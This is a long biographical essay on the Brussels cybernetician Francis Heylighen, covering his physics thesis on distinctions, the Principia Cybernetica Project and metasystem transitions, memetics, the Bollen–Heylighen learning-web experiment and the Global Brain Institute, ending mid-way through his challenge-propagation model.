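# Francis Heylighen: the career of a Brussels cybernetician

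## Physics training, doctorate and research posts in Brussels

Francis Heylighen (born 1960) is a Belgian cybernetician who has worked at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels, since 1982. People are most likely to have heard of him through Principia Cybernetica, a philosophy website he built in 1993, or through the idea that people and the Internet are forming a "global brain".

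Two concepts run through all of Heylighen's work. Cybernetics is the study of how systems, living or artificial, regulate themselves and pursue goals through feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with the setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold, whatever the cause. Self-organization is the appearance of order from local interactions, with no one directing the whole. In *Five Questions on Complexity*, a written interview from 2007, Heylighen explains how ants form trails to food in this way. An ant that has found food leaves a scent trail on its way home. Other ants tend to go where the scent is stronger, and they add to it if they find food too, while a trail that leads nowhere evaporates. The colony ends up with an efficient network of trails without any ant planning it.

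### Degrees and posts

Heylighen earned his degree in mathematical physics in 1982 and his doctorate in 1987, both at the VUB and both *summa cum laude* according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *F. Heylighen*, a biographical sketch on his own site. In 1983 he became a researcher for the Belgian National Fund for Scientific Research (NFWO). He gained tenure with the fund in 1994 and became a research professor at the VUB in 2001. In the sketch he dates his work at the VUB from 1982, a year before the NFWO post. He may have started in the physics department after graduating and before the fund began to pay him, though this is a guess.

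The NFWO pays its researchers a salary, and they work at a university. Its posts are ranked, and a researcher could stay in them for a long time. One neurophysiologist, whose CV is on the site of the Collège de France, was a research assistant of the fund from 1970 to 1974 and a senior research assistant until 1979, and also lectured at Leuven in the later years. Heylighen held a fairly senior post by 1996, when the Ars Electronica festival in Austria introduced him as a Senior Research Associate of the NFWO working at the VUB.

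The arrangement probably mattered a good deal for someone with Heylighen's interests, because a researcher on the fund's payroll is freer to work on other subjects than a lecturer with physics courses to teach. His annotated list, *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, has entries for 1991 and 1992, before he had tenure, on a hypertext interface, on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory of self-actualization, on the evolution of cooperation and, with the social psychologist Frank Van Overwalle, on the causes of emotions.

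Heylighen had never meant to be only a physicist. In the 2007 interview he recalls hesitating between biology, physics, philosophy and literature, and choosing physics because he could not expect to learn its mathematics on his own. He also dates his two guiding principles to his school years. The first is that variation and selection shape ideas and societies as well as species, and the second is that nothing exists by itself, only in relation to other things. He was recalling a period some thirty years earlier, but both principles are easy to find in his doctoral thesis.

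His accounts of who influenced him differ in emphasis. In a podcast interview, Hunger for Wholeness' *How All this Complexity is Unified with Francis Heylighen (Part 1)*, he names Ilya Prigogine, the Nobel laureate who studied self-organizing systems at the neighbouring university, as part of the inspiration for his doubts about a clockwork universe. In 2007 he recalled that the courses taught by Prigogine's former collaborators inspired him less than Diederik Aerts, a young researcher working on the foundations of quantum mechanics. The preface to his thesis, written in January 1987, is the more reliable source. In it he credits Aerts with a great influence on his early research, though he adds that the two often disagreed about strategy. He also thanks Jean Reignier, who gave him a place in the department of theoretical physics, and members of the artificial intelligence laboratory that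 Luc Steels led at the VUB. He learned about cognitive science from that laboratory and from a group in Ghent that the philosopher Leo Apostel had founded.

### "Representation and Change"

Heylighen defended the thesis before the Faculty of Sciences on 26 March 1987. The Ghent group Communication & Cognition published it almost unaltered as a book in 1990. In *Representation and Change*, Heylighen (1987) begins by criticizing the models of physics for describing change through things that do not change, such as permanent particles, absolute space and time, and eternal laws. He asks how to generalize these models to deeper kinds of change.

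Heylighen's unit of analysis is the distinction. Anyone who models the world has to sort it into classes, treating some differences as important and ignoring the rest. For example, people see many different spectra of light as "red". A model that included every difference would be as complicated as the world and could not produce predictions in time to be useful. Objects, properties, states, and the division between before and after are all distinctions in this sense.

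In classical mechanics, he argues, every one of these distinctions stays fixed. For the states of a system he puts it as a formula. If *f* is the rule that turns a state into a later state, then

*s*₁ ≠ *s*₂ if and only if *f*(*s*₁) ≠ *f*(*s*₂).

Different states always lead to different states and always come from different states. For example, a planet started from two slightly different positions would follow two different orbits that never merge. An astronomer who knows the planet's present position and velocity can therefore calculate where it will be next year and where it was last year.

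A cup of coffee left overnight cools to room temperature whether it began at 90 degrees or at 60, and in the morning nobody can tell from a thermometer which it was. The process has destroyed a distinction. Heylighen's *Distinction Dynamics* (1992) uses a breaking glass to show how a distinction is created. Describing where a rigid body is takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. When the glass breaks into two pieces, a physicist needs twelve, and the model of the single glass does not include the other six. When two magnets snap together, the count drops from twelve to six. Newton's laws work well before and after each event, but a model that fixes its list of objects at the start does not cover the event itself, in which that list changes.

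Heylighen, in *Non-Rational Cognitive Processes as Changes of Distinctions* (1990), sorts processes into four types according to what happens to the distinctions between states:

| What happens to distinctions | Relation between earlier and later states | Predictable? | Reversible? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conserved | one-to-one | yes | yes | a planet's orbit |
| Destroyed | many-to-one | yes | no | settling into thermal equilibrium |
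| Created | one-to-many | no | yes | a path that branches (an idealized case) |
| Created and destroyed | many-to-many | no | no | self-organization |

A physicist might reply that the glass consists of atoms that obey the same laws throughout, so nothing new appears at that level of description when it breaks. Heylighen's answer draws on his 1989 article "Causality as Distinction Conservation", which he summarizes in *The Principle of Causality* on Principia Cybernetica Web. He reads the old maxim that equal causes have equal effects both forwards, to predict the future, and backwards, to reconstruct the past. Together the two readings amount to the formula above, so causality and the conservation of distinctions are the same thing.

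But the maxim is useful only if "equal" means "similar enough", because no two states of the whole world are exactly equal. Heylighen's example is a coin balanced on its edge. A draught, a tremor in the table or a slight excess of air molecules on one side decides which way it falls. Each microscopic cause has its own effect, as the law requires, but the law can't be used to predict the outcome, because it is useful in practice only where small differences in causes lead to small differences in effects.

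This is a fair answer, but it narrows the claim. Heylighen identifies a limit on models whose objects and variables someone has chosen in advance, not a process that the mechanics of atoms forbids. His thesis supports this reading. In its extended summary, *Representation and Change* on the Principia Cybernetica Web, he traces the loss and gain of distinctions in irreversible processes to the interplay between what a large-scale observer can see and the small-scale detail the observer cannot.

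Heylighen proposes that new distinctions arise through variation and selection. Existing parts recombine, unstable combinations fall apart, and a stable one persists as a new thing that stands out from its surroundings. He admits that "the stable survives" is a tautology, but argues that the laws of logic are tautologies too and still help people to reason. In the last chapters of the book, he sketches a formal version in which the distinctions in a model form an algebra. A classical process maps the algebra onto itself, and a non-classical process maps it onto a different one. The book's blurb calls this a first sketch, which seems right, because it is a language for classifying theories and does not yield new predictions in physics.

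The classification covers a wide range of physics. Measurement in quantum mechanics fails to conserve certain distinctions between states, because the experimenter can never fully control the microscopic state of the apparatus. In thermodynamics, systems lose distinctions as they approach equilibrium. Relativity does not conserve the distinction between simultaneous and non-simultaneous events.

Heylighen had worked on that last problem before, with Torgny Sjödin, a colleague in Reignier's department. In special relativity, observers who move relative to each other can disagree about the order of two events that are too far apart for light to travel from one to the other. This is harmless if nothing travels faster than light, because neither event can then affect the other. But if faster-than-light particles, or tachyons, carried a message, for some observers it would arrive before it was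 sent. In *Tachyons imply the existence of a priviledged frame*, Sjödin and Heylighen (1985) worked out what avoiding this would require. They concluded that such signals would single out one frame of reference as privileged, in a way experimenters could detect, and that time order would stay intact only if everyone set their clocks by an absolute standard instead of Einstein's.

So faster-than-light signals would bring back an absolute "now", one of the fixed distinctions of classical physics. In his thesis, Heylighen instead starts from the assumption that information cannot travel in a circle back to where it started, and derives from it the incomplete ordering of before and after that relativity describes. He applies the same assumption to the quantum puzzle he and Sjödin had discussed, the correlations between measurements on distant particles. He argues that no information passes between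 the particles, so the correlations do not conflict with relativity.

In the 2007 interview Heylighen says that he "basically abandoned" the foundations of physics after the defence and moved into cybernetics and systems theory. Judging by his publication list, the change was more gradual. Three substantial papers on the foundations of physics appeared in 1990, though all in journals of cybernetics and systems research. The move had also begun earlier than he suggests, since in the preface of January 1987 he already asks readers to classify the work as systems theory. The change of field was more or less complete by 1990, when he joined the Principia Cybernetica Project.

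### The Center Leo Apostel

In 1995 the VUB gained a centre for research across disciplines, the Center Leo Apostel (CLEA). Apostel (1925–1995), who had taught at the VUB and Ghent, gave the university the money from the Solvay prize he had received for his life's work so that it could set up the centre. According to CLEA, Aerts was its founding director. Heylighen was an associate director by 1996, according to the Ars Electronica biography, and called himself co-director in the 2003 version of his sketch. He later led the centre.

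The three men had known one another for years. In the thesis, Heylighen thanks Apostel for his "warm friendship" and mentions a Transdisciplinary Research Group that he had formed with several VUB psychologists and others. Heylighen's later list, also titled *Scientific Publications Francis Heylighen*, includes an article published in a VUB journal in 1988, whose Dutch title means "Project for a Transdisciplinary Research Center". He evidently wanted such a centre seven years before there was one. The title alone does not show whether his plan influenced Apostel's gift.

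The Center Leo Apostel (CLEA) did not exist until 1995, but some accounts place Heylighen there much earlier. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel writes in *Francis Heylighen* that he had held a research position there since 1982. Goertzel most likely combined the year Heylighen began at the VUB with the place where he was working when Goertzel wrote the profile. Heylighen's website makes this mistake easy, because its copy of his 1990 article on non-rational thinking carries the centre's address, which he must have added later.

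### Formal language and measured happiness

Two of Heylighen's collaborations took him far from physics. In one, he and the linguist Jean-Marc Dewaele looked for a way to measure how formal a piece of language is. They define formality, in its deeper sense, as the avoidance of ambiguity. "She'll bring it here tomorrow" is clear only to someone who knows who is speaking, where and when. "The courier will deliver the contract to the Ghent office on 4 March" is clear to almost anyone. Sentences like the second need more nouns, adjectives, articles and prepositions, so Heylighen and Dewaele's F-score rises with the frequency of these words. It falls with the frequency of interjections and of pronouns, verbs and adverbs, which are more common in sentences like the first.

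They found that the score, which they call coarse-grained, separated more formal from less formal genres in samples of Dutch, French, Italian and English. A factor analysis, a statistical method for finding the main dimensions along which samples differ, also produced something close to the F-score as the most important dimension. This result is more persuasive because the researchers did not specify the dimension in advance. They reported weaker, preliminary evidence that introverts and people with more education speak more formally. The paper circulated unpublished from 1994 and appeared in 2002 in *Foundations of Science*, a journal that CLEA publishes and Aerts edits, so the researchers did not have to convince an editor from outside Heylighen's circle.

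In 2000, Heylighen and the physician Jan Bernheim published two articles on whether the world is getting better, "Global Progress I" and "II", in the *Journal of Happiness Studies*. Heylighen was on the journal's editorial board by 2003. They measured progress by the social and economic conditions associated with happiness in different nations, and found that quality of life was increasing. In the second article, they discussed the evolutionary mechanisms behind the increase and its side effects.

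In his biographical sketch, Heylighen writes that he and Bernheim had "shown" how to measure progress objectively. That is a strong word, because even if people in richer or healthier countries are happier, a country may not become happier as it grows richer or healthier. Its people may simply come to expect more. In a shorter version of the work, from 2001, Heylighen and Bernheim added a discussion of why measurements based on people's answers about their happiness suffer from what they called "relativistic" distortions, and how to keep these small.

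## The Principia Cybernetica Project and editorial work

The Principia Cybernetica Project (PCP) was an attempt to build a complete philosophical system out of cybernetics and the theory of evolution, with researchers in different countries writing it together over computer networks. The name alludes to *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to give mathematics a foundation in logic. Heylighen joined the project in 1990.

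### Who founded it

Valentin Turchin (1931–2010) was a Soviet physicist who became a leading researcher in artificial intelligence in Moscow. He founded the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International, and the Soviet authorities forced him to emigrate in 1977. He later taught computer science at City College in New York. Cliff Joslyn was a systems theorist and software engineer at the State University of New York at Binghamton. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *History of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, Turchin wanted to develop a philosophy with many authors. Joslyn, who came into contact with him in 1987, suggested writing it as hypertext, with short pages linked to each other. The two then founded the project.

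Joslyn and Turchin started the project before Heylighen joined. In *First public introduction of the Principia Cybernetica Project*, a message to a mailing list dated 23 December, Joslyn and Turchin (1989) name themselves as the only organizers and editors and write that they are looking for like-minded researchers to join them. Heylighen answered with detailed comments and became the third editor in spring 1990. In *Glimpsing the Global Brain* (Heylighen and Wilson, 2021), a conversation with the biologist David Sloan Wilson, Heylighen himself recalls meeting two people who "had started something", and on his CLEA profile he calls Turchin the founder.

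Goertzel, however, names all three men as founders in 1989, which is an easy mistake to make. Heylighen (2000) gives the correct dates on the first page of *Foundations and Methodology for an Evolutionary World View* but later calls the editors "the three people that were there from the beginning". Heylighen did not found the project, but "founding editor" is fair if it means that he belonged to the board that ran it from its first public meeting, in the summer of 1990. The newsletter, the workshops and the website all came after he joined, and he did much of the work on them.

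He had been thinking along similar lines, though. In 1989 he published a proposal for an international network for research on complexity. In his publication list, Heylighen describes a Dutch article from 1984 as "a very first attempt at a theory of metasystem transitions", the concept at the centre of Turchin's philosophy. The article argued that science, art, philosophy and mystical experience are each a first step towards thinking beyond concepts and symbols. This shows that he was interested in such transitions before he met Turchin, but not that he reached the concept independently, because he wrote the description later and Turchin's book on the subject had been out in English since 1977.

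### Metasystem transitions

A metasystem transition is the evolutionary step in which separate systems come under a new, higher level of control. The standard example is the origin of multicellular organisms. A single-celled organism feeds and reproduces on its own. If the copies stay together when it divides, the only control over them at first is whatever makes them stick to each other. Over many generations, the cells specialize and form tissues and organs. They still live and divide, but as parts of an animal whose hormones and nerves regulate what each cell does.

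In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition*, Turchin and Joslyn express the general pattern as a formula. If *A* is the activity at the top level of the old system and *A′* is the activity of the new level, then

control of *A* = *A′*.

They apply the formula repeatedly to get a history of animal life. The control of position is movement, and the control of movement is a simple reflex. The control of reflexes is learning by association, the control of association is human thought, and the control of thought is culture. They find the same pattern in computers. A mechanical calculator does arithmetic, a stored program controls the arithmetic, and a compiler for a language such as Fortran produces the program.

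The formula makes metasystem transitions easy to find, perhaps too easy. Turchin and Joslyn count both an army of conscripts and the first clump of cells as cases of control, although they say that only the laws of nature hold the clump together. What counts as a transition therefore depends heavily on what "control" means. The editors agreed on a new definition of control only in June 1996, seven years into the project, and Joslyn proposed a new way of representing it a year later, according to Principia Cybernetica Web's *PCP-news digest 1996-98*.

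Heylighen's own version is somewhat stricter than Turchin's. It requires that the variety of possible actions increase, usually because many systems have come together, and that a control emerge that selects among these actions according to the situation. A clump of cells has the variety, but it does not qualify until something in it affects which cells do what.

### Actions, models and values

In his review of the project's first ten years, Heylighen sets out the philosophy as a whole. He holds that reality is fundamentally made of actions, such as the decay of a radioactive particle or the bonding of two atoms. Things arise from these actions by variation and selection, the mechanism he had used in his thesis to explain new distinctions. Here he extends it to everything, including the fundamental laws of physics. This part is more of a programme than a theory, because he does not explain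 what other laws there were or what eliminated them.

Knowledge consists of models, and a model is useful because it is simpler than the world and therefore runs faster. An animal that can predict that a ledge will not hold its weight can rule out stepping on it before the attempt kills it. Models are subjective because each organism constructs them for its own purposes, but they are also objective because models that predict badly tend not to last. Heylighen concludes that there are no absolute truths, only theories with more or less power to predict, and that two theories can predict equally well without either being wrong.

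The basic value in PCP's ethics is the continuation of evolution. Heylighen derives fitness, meaning survival and reproduction, from this value, and then more familiar values such as health, knowledge and freedom.

A standard philosophical objection to any ethics of this kind is that facts about what evolution has favoured can't alone show that anything is good. Heylighen accepts this and agrees that people are free to choose their goals. But he replies that people whose goals are incompatible with survival will disappear, so anyone who wants to avoid disappearing must do everything to maximize survival. He also warns against treating past evolution as a guide. For example, natural selection favoured selfishness and nepotism, but a large society needs moral rules that curb both.

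This reply avoids the fallacy, but it applies only to people who already want to survive. Even for them, wanting to survive is far from wanting to *maximize* survival, because a person can want to live and still accept some danger for freedom or art. It is also unclear whose survival counts. Heylighen calls this the main remaining problem, since what is best for an individual is often not best for society, and what is best for society may harm the planet.

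### The reaction to the "Cybernetic Manifesto"

Turchin and Joslyn had already taken the value of survival much further. In October 1989, before Heylighen joined, they wrote Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Cybernetic Manifesto*, which predicts that some people will connect their nervous systems directly and become immortal "human super-beings". Integration would be voluntary, and probably only a small part of humanity would choose it. The rest would live on as "human plankton", unable to compete with the integrated part, which would ultimately control the universe.

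The two men wanted to provoke a reaction, and did. Heylighen and Joslyn describe it in *Criticisms of Principia Cybernetica*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, so this account of the critics' arguments comes from the people they criticized. The most outspoken critic was the computer scientist Joseph Goguen, who took words like "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous, totalitarian ideology. The charge was odd in Turchin's case, given why he had left the Soviet Union. Turchin and Joslyn replied that they used these words in a technical sense, that human freedom was essential to their philosophy, and that a new level of control increases a system's freedom.

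This is true of the whole system but not always of its parts. An animal can do far more than an amoeba can, but one of its liver cells can do far less. In the Manifesto, Turchin and Joslyn acknowledge that integration and freedom conflict, and argue that a society which suppresses individual creativity will reach an evolutionary dead end. They call for a synthesis of the two but do not say how to achieve it. Goguen's objection therefore had some substance, even if it was partly a misunderstanding about vocabulary.

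Goguen also objected to the aim of consensus, arguing that no viewpoint should be privileged. The editors answered that new ideas come from confronting different opinions, and that people who do not try to agree will keep the opinions they have. They did not expect full agreement soon. In their first proposal, Joslyn and Turchin had even allowed for a "null consensus", in which the system would record "P or not P" if one contributor asserted P and another denied it. This would keep the system consistent, but because "P or not P" is always true, a reader would not learn from it who was right.

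The editors chose their words more carefully after this. Ten years later Heylighen still presented "cybernetic immortality", the survival of a person's mental organization in some other material, as a possible long-term goal, but he left out the reference to plankton.

### The website

In March 1993 the project opened an FTP server in Brussels for downloading its texts, and in July it opened a web server. The editors write in the project's history that this was the first web server in Belgium. Only they make the claim, but it is plausible, because they recall only some 200 web servers in the world at the time. In *Principia Cybernetica Information Server*, Heylighen (1994) announced that the site had more than 600 documents. Many of his readers had never used the web, so he explained what it was and how to request the pages by e-mail.

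Each page, or "node", dealt with one concept. It linked up to a more general page and usually down to more specific ones. Concepts mentioned in the text linked to their own pages, if they had them. Someone reading about metasystem transitions could go up to the general theory, down to examples from biology, or across to "control". The editors distinguished consensus nodes, on which they all agreed, from individual contributions in the general spirit of the project. Readers could click on "Add comment" under any page and write a criticism or question, which the site published immediately as a new page. By 2000 there were about 500 of these discussion pages, roughly as many as the pages the editors had selected.

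According to the project's history, the site received a few dozen requests a day at first and about 8,000 a day by 1998. There must have been fewer readers than requests, because one person reading several pages makes several requests. The site received an honorable mention for document design in the 1994 Best of the Web competition. Heylighen (1994) notes in *Principia Cybernetica Web and the "Best of the Web" awards* that the winner was a travel story with splendid photographs but not much hypertext design.

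Joslyn had wanted hypertext with typed links, which specify how two pages are related, whereas ordinary links show only that they are related. For example, a typed link could state that a thermostat *is a kind of* control system. If another page states that every control system has a goal, a program could infer that a thermostat has one. A large network of such links would let computers draw conclusions from the philosophy and look for contradictions in it.

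In Principia Cybernetica Web's *Progress Report* of October 1994, Heylighen and Joslyn scored the project against the 13 goals in its first proposal and gave it 9 points, or 69 percent. Most of the points were for things that hypertext or the web made easy, such as letting people read the material in different orders, and the editors gave the web much of the credit. The goals they marked "mostly no" included expressing the relations between concepts and unifying the terminology of different disciplines. The score seems generous, since these goals were close to the purpose of the whole project. In 2000 Heylighen admitted that apart from one small experiment they had not really used typed links, partly because they had underestimated how complex the task was.

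The project also drew fewer outside contributors than the editors had hoped. Heylighen's explanation is that specialists got no academic credit for writing pages, while many of the people who did want to write about everything were amateurs with their own theories. Three people therefore wrote most of the philosophy. The site did have loyal readers. In December 1997 a power cut destroyed the server's hard disk, and the editors' latest backup was six months old. They asked for help on their mailing list and restored the site from complete copies that two readers had.

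### Meetings and the work with Donald Campbell

Heylighen chaired the first Principia Cybernetica workshop, at the VUB in July 1991. The call for papers (Principia Cybernetica, 1990) limited attendance to about 35 people and invited work on subjects ranging from electronic publishing to immortality as a fundamental value. The cyberneticians Gordon Pask and Ranulph Glanville took part. Pask had welcomed the project from the start, although several of its critics came from his own school of thought, social constructivism. PCP later organized symposia in Namur, Vienna and Brussels.

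The fullest statement of the theory appeared in 1995 as a special issue of the journal *World Futures*, put together by the three editors. Heylighen and Joslyn explain in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Special Issue on "The Quantum of Evolution"* that they wanted to bring together similar schemes that other researchers had developed independently of Turchin. William Powers, who had proposed a hierarchy of control levels in 1973, wrote about the origin of life. Other contributors applied the theory to computer programs that manipulate other programs. The editors acknowledged that there was no consensus yet on many basic questions.

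For the same issue, Heylighen wrote a long article with Donald T. Campbell, an American psychologist best known for his work on research methods. Campbell was an associate of the project, and Heylighen had adopted his idea that knowledge can substitute for selection by the environment. In it, they asked how far human society fits Turchin's concept.

Individuals who resemble one another tend to compete for the same things, which can leave everyone worse off. Cooperation would be better for the group, but anyone who takes the benefits without contributing does better still, so cooperation tends to break down. Heylighen and Campbell argue that shared controls, such as conformity, can prevent this. If people adopt the beliefs of those around them, a group can keep a rule such as "do not steal" even though members would gain by breaking it. Once cooperation is stable, members can specialize.

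The cells of an animal and the members of an ant colony are closely integrated. Humans are not, because people who cooperate also compete. Heylighen and Campbell call human sociality "ambivalent" and society a weakly integrated metasystem. They discuss four things that hold society together, each with weaknesses: mutual monitoring, conscience, law and markets. They expect global integration to be slow and difficult.

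Heylighen and Campbell's paper is the project's most careful work on society, and it considerably qualifies the Manifesto, in which Turchin and Joslyn compared a society to an organism and predicted a world government. Heylighen and Campbell keep the comparison but use it to show how people differ from cells.

### Why the project stopped

On his 2018 home page, Heylighen describes PCP as "essentially dormant after the death of its founder". Turchin's death in April 2010 must have mattered, but the project had probably lost momentum earlier. While Turchin was still alive, Goertzel wrote that Turchin was spending most of his time on his own research and a start-up company, and that Joslyn was mainly occupied with data analysis. Only Heylighen was still concentrating on PCP. The board had never taken on a fourth editor. Heylighen explained in 2000 that nobody else's ambitions had been close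 enough to theirs. This spared them quarrels but left no one to take over. By 2010 Heylighen was leading his own research group.

### Journals and edited books

In 1996 Heylighen co-founded the *Journal of Memetics*, the project's longest-running offshoot under his editorship. Memetics is the study of how ideas, habits and other pieces of culture spread. It treats them as "memes", which people copy, alter and pass on, and which evolve by variation and selection much as genes do. Heylighen had already used memes in 1992 to explain how cooperation could survive among selfish individuals.

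The journal grew out of PCP's mailing list. Hans-Cees Speel was its first managing editor, and Bruce Edmonds set up the website. The advisory board included the philosopher Daniel Dennett and, from 1997, Richard Dawkins, who had coined the word "meme". The first issue went online in May 1997, after the editors had accepted four papers and a book review. The journal's discussion list had 500 messages in its first five weeks, but the editors were still short of papers. Heylighen, who later became editor-in-chief, wrote in a 1998 editorial that the memetics community was "coming of age". The last issue appeared in 2005.

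He also edited or co-edited four books. The first, *Self-Steering and Cognition in Complex Systems* (1990), came from a 1987 conference in Brussels, before he was involved in PCP. The others were the workbook of the 1991 workshop, the *World Futures* issue of 1995, and *The Evolution of Complexity* (1999), from a symposium that PCP organized in Brussels in 1995. According to his biographical sketch on Principia Cybernetica Web, he was also on the editorial boards of *Informatica* and *Entropy* by 2003.

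## Global brain research, the ECCO group and the Global Brain Institute

By the mid-1990s Heylighen saw the Web, which he was using to publish the project's philosophy, as part of a metasystem transition already under way. He calls the outcome a global brain, which *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) defines as the intelligent network that people form with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. Nobody is in charge of this network, and its intelligence is distributed across people and machines rather than located in any single member.

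Wikipedia is Heylighen's most impressive example of how such a network coordinates itself. An unfinished article prompts a reader to correct or extend it, the new version prompts someone else, and the encyclopedia grows like an ant trail, without an editor assigning the work. But he regards Wikipedia as a kind of world memory, still far from a brain that acts on its own.

Heylighen credits the name "global brain" to the British physicist Peter Russell, and his history of the idea distinguishes three older traditions. Organicists compared society to a living body. The philosopher Herbert Spencer developed this comparison in detail in the 19th century, but thought it failed for the mind, because consciousness in a society is spread over all its members. Encyclopedists wanted to make all human knowledge available to everyone. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet imagined people reading any passage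 from an armchair, on their own screen, and the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain" soon afterwards. Emergentists expected a higher level of consciousness to arise. The best known is the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who called the layer of collective thought around the Earth the noosphere.

Heylighen criticizes all three approaches. He argues that organicists neglect conflict and so tend to defend society as it is, and that encyclopedists underestimate how hard it is to fit the world's knowledge into one scheme. He is most critical of the emergentists, who he thinks assume that a global brain will appear if people communicate enough. One of them, the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress, pointed out that the world would soon have ten billion people, about as many as the brain has neurons. Heylighen replies that the brain has closer to 100 billion neurons,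 and that the argument was only a loose analogy.

Heylighen aimed to contribute a mechanism for the global brain. In Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, a popular account, he complains that none of the proposals he had read made clear how the network would learn, think or solve problems.

### The learning web

Heylighen worked on this with his doctoral student Johan Bollen, an experimental psychologist whose post the Flemish research fund paid for. They started from the problem that the Web was hard to navigate, because authors made all its links by hand and each saw only a small part of it. In the brain, a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active in close succession, a principle known as Hebb's rule. Bollen and Heylighen wanted Web links to grow stronger in the same way when readers followed them.

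In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) describe three rules for strengthening links between pages. When a reader goes from page A to page B and then to page C, the frequency rule adds 1 to the strength of each link the reader followed. The transitivity rule adds 0.5 to the link from A to C, on the assumption that C is also relevant to someone reading A. The symmetry rule adds 0.3 to each link in the reverse direction, from B to A and from C to B.

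The table applies these bonuses to an invented case, in which readers go from "father" to "family" to "house".

| Link | Rule | Gain from one reader | Gain from four readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| father → family | frequency | 1 | 4 |
| family → house | frequency | 1 | 4 |
| father → house | transitivity | 0.5 | 2 |
| family → father | symmetry | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| house → family | symmetry | 0.3 | 1.2 |

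Each page shows only its ten strongest links. For example, the tenth word on the "father" page might be "road", with a strength of 2.0, while "house" is hidden with 0.2. After four readers, "house" has 2.2 and replaces "road", provided nobody has chosen "road" in the meantime. Readers can now click on "house" directly, and every click adds 1. If nobody does, other words overtake it and it disappears again. This is another case of variation and selection, in which transitivity and symmetry create new links and readers decide which survive.

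To test the rules, Bollen and Heylighen took the 150 most frequent nouns from a collection of English texts, gave the links between them small random strengths, and invited volunteers from newsgroups and mailing lists. Volunteers saw a word with ten others below it, clicked on the one they associated with it most strongly, and continued from there, making about ten clicks on average. Bollen and Heylighen ran the experiment twice, three months apart, and used the symmetry rule only the second time. Each run drew over 600 people, for a total of about 1,200, although the figure in the abstract is "several thousands".

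The network organized itself quickly. At the start, the list under "mind" began with "table", "order", "figure" and "party". After 4,200 clicks, it began with "thought", "idea", "knowledge" and "view". In the final network of the second run, the researchers found nine clusters of related words, which they gave labels such as "Time", "Space" and "Movement". The clusters in the two runs overlapped by 76 percent, although the random starting links and the volunteers differed. At least 6 of the 20 strongest links had gained strength through transitivity or symmetry before readers began choosing them directly.

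In the first run, readers drifted into a group of densely linked words and stayed there. Few visited the words outside it, so those words' links developed little. The symmetry rule reduced this problem by creating links out of the group. Bollen and Heylighen also admit that two runs are too few to prove that the result is stable.

The experiment shows that clicks can recover associations between common words when people are asked for associations. On the Web, people are usually looking for information, and a promising title may lead to a useless page. The experiment also had 150 nodes instead of millions, and none of the volunteers stood to gain by pushing a particular word up the list, as the owner of a commercial page would. It therefore did not test whether the rules would have helped anyone find anything on the Web.

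Bollen and Heylighen saw some of these difficulties. They suggested rewarding a link only if the reader stayed on the page for a while, and noted that servers would have to exchange more information about a reader's path than the Web's protocol allowed. They also answered the objection that popular links would crowd out original ones, arguing that an author's own links would stay unchanged and that specialized pages attract readers who know the subject and are likely to choose well. The second argument seems fair for an article on tachyons but less so for a page on a political controversy.

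In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) propose a "thinking" web in which a search spreads from each word to the words linked to it. In their example, a dog keeps licking a mirror. A search for "dog", "licking" and "mirror" might find nothing, but if it spreads to "animal", "touching" and "glass", it could find an article about animals that like to touch glass surfaces. They thought people might later send out such searches through implants that read their thoughts.

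None of this reached the Web as a whole. Goertzel reports that the limits of web software had kept the experimental systems off even the Principia Cybernetica site. In Principia Cybernetica's *Learning Webs*, last modified in 2005, Bollen and Heylighen still write that extending the approach to the entire Web "might" produce a global brain. By then Bollen had left for posts in the United States. Online shops and video sites now routinely learn from their users' choices in a broadly similar way, though they did not necessarily get the idea from Brussels.

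### From discussion group to institute

The Global Brain Group began in 1996 as a mailing list for researchers interested in the subject. Its members included Turchin, Russell, Mayer-Kress and the French futurologist Joël de Rosnay. Goertzel, in his profile of Heylighen, names him as the sole founder, but Heylighen wrote on a Principia Cybernetica page in 1999, and again in 2011, that he and Goertzel had founded it. Goertzel was most likely a co-founder, since Heylighen had little reason to share credit that was his alone. The group held its first workshop, *From Intelligent Networks to the Global Brain*, at the VUB on 3–5 July 2001. Otherwise it was a place for discussion and had no research programme of its own.

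Heylighen created a proper research group, Evolution, Complexity and Cognition (ECCO), at the VUB in 2004. That date fits the history of the group's seminars, which were in their tenth annual series when Veitas (2013) presented *ChallProp*, a program for simulating the global brain. The seminars were free and open to anyone, and their subjects that autumn ranged from a theory of personality to the principle of least action in physics.

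The members' research was almost as varied. Carlos Gershenson, a Mexican computer scientist, studied self-organizing systems such as traffic lights that adapt to approaching cars without a central computer setting the timetable. Clément Vidal, a philosopher, defended a thesis in May 2013 on the meaning of life from a cosmological perspective. David Weinbaum, who also coordinated the seminars, wrote about how problems spreading through a network could serve as a model of cognition. In *Cognitive Development of the Web*, Viktoras Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) treat people, technology, institutions and culture as a single "super-organism" and argue that its development depends on both the individuals in it and the patterns that emerge from their interactions.

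The Global Brain Institute (GBI) grew out of both groups. In *The Future Internet as a Global Brain*, Heylighen told the seminar's mailing list in autumn 2011 that ECCO would soon launch the institute with sponsorship from the Internet investor Yuri Milner. A 2013 page on web3.lu gives January 2012 as the founding date. Heylighen set up the institute within CLEA, which names the Yuri Milner Foundation as the donor and calls the donation "substantial" without giving a sum. The money came from one source, which may be relevant to what happened to the institute later.

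### Challenge propagation

The GBI's main task was to build a mathematical model of the global brain. The learning web dealt only with documents, but by 2012 people were also using the Internet to sell things, find work and organize themselves. Heylighen needed a unit more general than a page, so he chose the challenge, any problem or opportunity that gives someone a reason to act.

In *Foundations for a Mathematical Model of the Global Brain*, Heylighen describes how the model works. Each agent, a person for instance, has a list of numbers for its needs and another for its present situation. The challenge is the difference between the two:

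challenge = situation − need.

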